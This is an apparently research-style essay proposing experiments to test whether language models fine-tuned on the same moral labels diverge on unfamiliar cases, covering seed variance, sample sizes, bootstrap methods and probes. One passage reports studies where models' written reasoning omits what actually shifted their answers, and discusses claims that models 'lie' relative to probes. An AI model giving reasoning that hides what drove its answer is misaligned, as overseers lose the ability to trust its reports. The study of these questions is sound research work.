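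The oldest study comes closest to the right comparison. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large were trained on the same verdicts and had almost the same accuracy on ordinary cases, but they disagreed on at least one in eight hard cases. Both models are very small by current standards, and a comparison of only two models can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the random seed.

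## What evidence would show that models equal on the data diverge on moral judgments

To test this convincingly, researchers would train many models on the same moral labels, check that they do equally well on ordinary cases, and count how often they disagree on unfamiliar ones. They would then repeat this with more labels to see how the amount of disagreement changes. No published study appears to have done all of this with moral labels, though researchers have tried most of the parts separately.

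### An experiment that separates amount from variety

The experiment could run as follows:

1. Write the separating cases before training anything, and record the verdict that each candidate concept gives. Keep the topics of these cases out of the training data.
2. Draw nested subsets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 labels from one moral dataset, so that each larger subset contains the smaller ones. Repeat the draw several times.
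3. Fine-tune many copies of one base model on each subset, changing only the seed.
4. Repeat step 3 with other base models.
5. Separately, hold the number of labels at 10,000 and change what they cover. One version adds topics, another adds countries, and a third adds separating cases on topics that the test doesn't use.
6. Keep the models whose accuracy on ordinary held-out cases falls within a tolerance chosen in advance, and measure how often they agree on those cases.
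7. Ask the same models about the separating cases, and measure how often they disagree.

Steps 3, 6 and 7 follow the protocol of D'Amour and colleagues, and the other steps add the amount and variety of data.

Writing the cases before seeing the models' answers matters because choosing cases by those answers distorts the result. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five leading models with and without extended reasoning. On 79 scenarios selected because the models agreed perfectly without reasoning, agreement fell to 0.95 with reasoning, where 1 is perfect. Some drop was likely regardless of reasoning's effect, because perfect agreement can only stay the same or fall.

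The length of training also has to stay fixed. When Jordan trained networks on small photographs for four passes through the data, the standard deviation of their true accuracy across runs was 0.52 percentage points. With 64 passes, it was 0.033. If models trained on larger datasets also got more training steps, the extra steps could make them more alike, which would look like an effect of the extra data.

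### Making accuracy equal

More labels usually make models more accurate, which by itself reduces disagreement. Earlier studies that Jordan cites found that two independently trained networks disagree on ordinary cases about as often as each is wrong. If extra labels lower the error rate from 15% to 8%, disagreement on ordinary cases should fall by a similar amount, whatever happens on unfamiliar ones. So researchers need to compare equally accurate models at each dataset size and plot disagreement on ordinary and separating cases separately.

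Matching takes a large test. For yes/no questions, Jordan proves that the variance in test accuracy between equally good runs is about

error rate / (2 × number of test cases)

provided the runs are calibrated as a group, meaning that when 30% of them call a case "wrong", about 30% of such cases really are. With a 10% error rate and 1,000 test cases, equally good models vary with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. A rule that kept only models within one point of each other would then select partly on luck. With 10,000 cases, the figure is 0.2 points.

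Failing to find a difference between two models doesn't prove that they are equal either. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models, to reanalyse the scores of nine models on a test with 14,042 questions. After correction for the 36 pairwise comparisons, even a gap of 1.3 points between neighbours in the ranking was not statistically significant. A better test of equality is whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the tolerance.

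Training methods that give the same average accuracy can also differ in how much their models vary between runs. Jordan lowered average accuracy to 87.5% either by removing 80% of the training pictures or by turning off random flips and shifts. Variance between runs was 3.5 times as high with the second change as with the first. A test of the effect of more data should therefore keep every other training setting the same.

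### Other explanations for a disagreement

Four other things can make two models give different verdicts, and each needs its own control.

| Other explanation | Control |
| --- | --- |
| Randomness in the answers | Ask each model the same question several times |
| Sensitivity to wording | Ask about several retellings of each case |
| Cases on which people also split | Collect about 20 human verdicts per case and report results by level of agreement |
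| Poor comprehension | Ask non-moral questions of equal difficulty about similar stories |

Some models change their verdicts between runs more often than others. In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1% of stories, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 86.6%. Researchers should therefore subtract each model's own rate of self-disagreement, not an average for all models. Turning the randomness off isn't a solution, because it hides how close a verdict was. When Russo and colleagues turned it off, the gap between their models' pooled verdicts and the spread of human opinion grew from 22 points to 29.

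Retellings have to change more than a few details, because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the verdicts on 37.9% of dilemmas survived trivial edits but changed when the point of view changed. The experiment should also ask for a simple "wrong" or "not wrong", because people often disagree about how to classify free-form advice. In the same study, two people who sorted the models' advice into five verdicts agreed on 66% of answers, but they agreed on 89% when they only had to decide whether the answer blamed the narrator.

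Human disagreement is the hardest of the four to separate from the effect the experiment is meant to detect. The five models in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* split on scenarios including torture to find a ticking bomb and harmless breaches of taboos, which also divide people. Such harmless breaches also separate the harm rule from the norm rule. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), human annotators were unanimous on whether to report someone in only 61% of cases.

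Discarding every contested case would remove many of the most useful ones, so it's better to keep them and compare how often models disagree with how often people do. If 90% of people call an act acceptable, two people chosen at random will disagree about it 18% of the time, so two models that disagree on 15% of such acts are no more divided than people are. But if the models disagree on 40% of the acts that 99% of people accept, human disagreement can't explain the difference.

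To check comprehension, researchers could ask models whether anyone in a story was hurt and whether anyone broke a rule. If two models both answer that a pedestrian broke a rule and hurt nobody, but only one labels the act wrong, they probably differ in moral judgment rather than comprehension. Researchers could also test the models on non-moral puzzles of similar difficulty. If the models disagree just as often on those, their moral disagreement may only reflect difficulty with unfamiliar stories.

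Baek and colleagues found a straight-line relationship between models' agreement on ordinary pictures and their agreement on changed ones, which suggests another baseline. Researchers could fit such a line using harmless changes to moral stories, such as spelling mistakes, and test whether separating cases produce more disagreement than the line predicts. This works only where the relationship is linear, and *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) lists a question-answering dataset, SearchQA, among the cases where accuracy doesn't follow a line.

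### The measure and what its curves would mean

The natural measure is excess disagreement, which is how often two models disagree with each other minus how often each disagrees with itself. For each case, every model judges two randomly chosen retellings. Then

excess disagreement = *B* − *W*

where *B* is the share of comparisons between different models in which the verdicts differ, and *W* is the same share for two answers from one model.

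Each model should get its own random draw of retellings in *B*, so that details affecting both models don't hide a real difference. The subtraction then leaves only (*p* − *q*)², the part of the disagreement that comes from the models' different tendencies.

Researchers would plot this measure against the number of labels. The numbers below are invented to show the possible patterns, in percentage points.

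| | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 100,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cases, in every scenario | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Separating cases, if the set narrows | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Separating cases, if nothing changes | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Separating cases, if the set widens | 20 | 30 | 40 |

More labels could make models' moral judgments diverge further if models trained on few labels all rely on the same tendency from pretraining and the extra labels lead different training runs to learn different rules.

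A flat disagreement curve supports "no change" only if the experiment could have detected a change. A falling curve can mean that the models are converging on the wrong rule. If 100,000 labels lead every run to adopt the norm rule, disagreement on harmless breaches falls to zero, but every verdict on them is wrong. The plot should also show how often the models match the human verdict on cases where people mostly agree.

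The experiment on variety needs the same plot, with the number of labels fixed at 10,000. If covering more topics leaves the curve flat but including a few hundred cases that separate the models lowers it, the content of the data matters more than its breadth.

### How many cases

Suppose two models disagree on 15% of separating cases after training on the smaller dataset and on 10% after training on the larger one. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. The standard formula for the number of cases in each condition is

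*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.15 and *p*₂ = 0.10, this is 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 cases. Telling 12% from 10% would take about 3,800.

Using the same cases in both conditions can reduce the number of cases needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of paired analysis for language models and gives a sample-size formula for it. Suppose the models conflict on 8% of cases with both datasets, another 7% only with the smaller dataset, and another 2% only with the larger one. About 275 cases are then enough to detect the drop in conflict from 15% to 10%.

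These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Ten retellings of 68 stories also give 680 comparisons, but they contain much less information. If each story has *m* versions and the correlation between results for the same story is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 680 comparisons are equivalent to about 124 independent ones. The effect is often this large in practice. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each of 36 programming tasks 13 times and found factors of 2.4 to 12.4. Stories about the same kind of conflict are related too, so 680 variations on crossing an empty street would provide little evidence about dress codes or wedding customs.

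### Why trained runs are the unit that counts

Testing more cases can't make up for testing too few models. Ten models form 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because they share members. Suppose nine of the ten models follow the harm rule and one follows the norm rule. On harmless breaches, that one disagrees with the other nine, so nine of the 45 pairs (20%) conflict. Treating the pairs as independent would give a margin of error of about 12 points, but all nine conflicts come from one training run. With one such run in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all runs that would learn the norm rule is 0.3% to 45%. The true rate of disagreement could then be anywhere from about 0.5% to 49%.

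Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, make a related distinction between a model and the procedure that produced it. They pretrained BERT 25 times, with different starting weights and data orders, so that other researchers could make claims about the procedure. Their statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, handles both sources of uncertainty:

1. Draw a new list of training runs from the existing ones, allowing repeats.
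2. Draw a new list of test cases in the same way.
3. Calculate the result for the new lists.
4. Repeat many times, and use the spread of results as the uncertainty.

For disagreement between models, step 3 should skip pairs made of a run and its own copy, which have no real difference between them.

Getting this evidence can take many runs. If each run ends up following only one rule, as the stable runs did in the question-forming experiment by Qin and colleagues, only the share of runs following each rule matters. Detecting a fall in the norm rule's share from 30% to 10% takes about 60 runs at each dataset size, even though disagreement on harmless breaches falls from 42% to 18%. Testing three sizes therefore takes 180 runs for each base model. Fewer runs would be enough if they differed only in how closely they followed each rule.

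Sixty fine-tuning runs from one base model still sample only one base model. Testing whether more labels make base models converge requires several base models, and ideally several pretraining runs of each. Sellam and colleagues were able to repeat pretraining with BERT because each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Current models cost far more to pretrain, so this part of the experiment would probably have to use small models.

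### Searching for disagreement

If two models conflict on one case in a thousand, 680 random cases will probably contain one conflict or none. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) describes a way to search for such cases, using image classifiers that all recognise handwritten digits almost perfectly. The method takes two models and repeatedly adjusts an image so that one becomes more confident that it shows, say, a 3 and the other that it shows a 7. People then classify the finished image. Since the image can't be both, at least one model must be wrong.

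*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) applies the idea to pairs of sentences. The search doesn't need human answers until it has finished, so it takes less human work than asking people to invent cases that fool a model. It also doesn't require anyone to guess the rival rules first.

With moral cases, a language model could write thousands of stories and researchers could keep those on which the trained models conflict. Three precautions seem necessary:

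- **Confirm each conflict with new retellings.** If two identical models each contradict themselves 8% of the time, 10,000 stories will produce about 800 apparent conflicts with no real difference behind them.
- **Search with some runs and measure with others.** Otherwise, the results describe the quirks of the models used in the search.
- **Use the same amount of searching at every dataset size.** The number of confirmed conflicts per 10,000 stories is then comparable.

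A search can show that conflicts exist, but not how often users would encounter them, so it should supplement the cases written in advance. If it finds nothing, the models may agree everywhere or the search may have been too weak.

Researchers can also use conflicts to choose what to ask labellers next. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot first identifies which features of a task its training left unclear, then asks people to compare options with those features in mind. It learned the true reward faster than with standard methods of choosing questions. But the method depends on the robot identifying the unclear features correctly, and the experiments covered only a few features of tabletop tasks.

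### Whether a few models can represent all of them

Any such experiment samples a tiny part of the Rashomon set, and adding models can only raise the ambiguity it finds. Researchers comparing dataset sizes should therefore use the same number of models at each size, or the size with more models will look more divided. Average disagreement between pairs of models doesn't have this problem.

In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues tested how well a small sample of models can show the conflict among equally good ones. They built an artificial dataset in which half the test points had random labels, so equally good models should split evenly on those points. They then trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 examples, varying the seed and the settings, and these trees showed far less conflict than there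 really was. A sample of 200 trees, each trained on its own random redraw of 800 examples, came much closer to the real amount.

Real data gave similar results. For predictions of whether Americans have a job, varying only the seed and settings found the least conflict of any method compared. Redrawing the examples worked about as well as collecting a new dataset for every tree. On the COMPAS rearrest data, 500 varied trees gave an ambiguity of 48%, compared with 52% for the full set.

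This is the reason to repeat the draw in step 2. If every run learned from the same 10,000 labels, the experiment would probably understate the disagreement. Some runs should still share labels, since comparing them with the others would show how much disagreement comes from the seed and how much from the draw. However, decision trees are much simpler than language models, and the artificial and employment tests counted trees as equally good even if they were up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best.

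Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, provide evidence closer to language models. They fine-tuned BERT and other pretrained models with different seeds and kept 100 versions for each task, all within three points of the best. They then tested whether small groups of these models could identify unreliable predictions as well as all 100 could. The score for each case takes three steps:

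1. Average the models' probabilities and take the distance from 50%. This is the ensemble margin.
2. Change the input slightly and measure how far each model's probability moves on average.
3. Subtract the second number from the first, and send the case to a person if the result is too low.

For instance, if three models assign probabilities of 90%, 80% and 40% to the judgment "wrong", the average is 70% and the margin is 20 points. If small changes move the probabilities by 5 points on average, the score is 15.

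In a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, a single model failed to flag about 40% of its errors. Groups of three missed about 25%, and the full 100 missed about 15%. Most of the improvement beyond three models came by the tenth, so about ten may be enough to identify which cases are unstable. The proof requires many more. If every model's probability is within 20 points of the average and the score may fall short by 10 points, one term of the bound alone requires about 120 models for 95% confidence.

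Small groups of models came close to matching the behaviour of the full 100, but all 100 shared one pretrained model and one training set. The experiment by Frohnapfel and colleagues suggests that a set like this can miss many conflicts. Even the full 100 failed to flag some errors. For moral cases, the margin could help separate firm conflicts from near-ties, and retellings of a case could replace the small numerical changes to the input.

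### What internal evidence could add

If two models give the same verdicts on every test case but represent the cases differently, that is a reason to keep looking for conflicts. Liu and colleagues found that internal activity predicted how training on one value would affect others much better than the wording of the values' descriptions did, with a rank correlation of about 0.45 compared with 0.05. Researchers could therefore use internal activity to choose which values to set against each other in test cases meant to separate the models. They would still need those cases, because models that represent values similarly can prioritize different ones.

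A gap between a model's internal activity and its answers can also have several causes. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers about factual statements with the predictions of probes, which are small classifiers trained on the models' internal activity. The probes were often more accurate, which had led some researchers to conclude that the models were lying. In many cases, however, the probes were better calibrated on uncertain questions, and sometimes probes and answers each did better on different questions. A probe that detects "harm" in a case that the model calls acceptable is therefore weak evidence of a hidden rule.

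Stated reasons are easier to collect but may leave out what produced the verdict. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested this with questions such as how many spots all living giraffes have. A note linked the answer to a donation, so that a high estimate would help a good cause in one version and a bad cause in the other. The cause shifted every tested model's estimates, and the written reasoning didn't always mention this. Longer reasoning may not help, since *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that models' responses were slightly further from their stated values when they reasoned first (an average distance of 0.179, compared with 0.169 when they didn't).

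The models' stated reasons can still suggest hypotheses about how they differ. If one model's reasons refer to injuries and another's refer to rules, researchers can write a case in which someone breaks a rule but nobody is injured. The models' verdicts on that case would be the evidence of whether their judgments diverge.

### The closest existing tests

The reward-model study by Christian and colleagues comes closest to showing how a difference between models changes with the amount of human preference data, but it covers only single-word answers and has only one model for each combination of base model and amount of data. They measured two dimensions of value and warn that closing gaps on more dimensions may take more data.

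Few studies of moral judgment repeat the training, but *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trains a model on moral arguments three times and counts a change in the style of its answers as real only if it appears in all three runs. Its tests include 680 ambiguous scenarios and 709 fables, all unlike the training dilemmas. It also treats as separate questions whether a verdict stays the same when the options are reordered and whether the verdict is right. Three runs would be too few to estimate how often training leads to different rules, and the tests measure how training changes a model, not how its size affects disagreement between runs.

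Liu and colleagues have built much of what a larger experiment would need. They fine-tuned four base models on 66 values with demonstrations and on 49 of those values with preferences, which makes 460 trained models in total. That is more than the 180 runs calculated above for one base model, so an experiment of that size is feasible. However, their training sets had a fixed size of 4,000 preference pairs or about 5,000 demonstrations per value. They also wrote 11,188 test scenarios in which two values conflict, covering 2,029 pairs of values. That is about 5.5 scenarios per pair on average, so a study of one conflict, such as honesty against kindness, would need many more.
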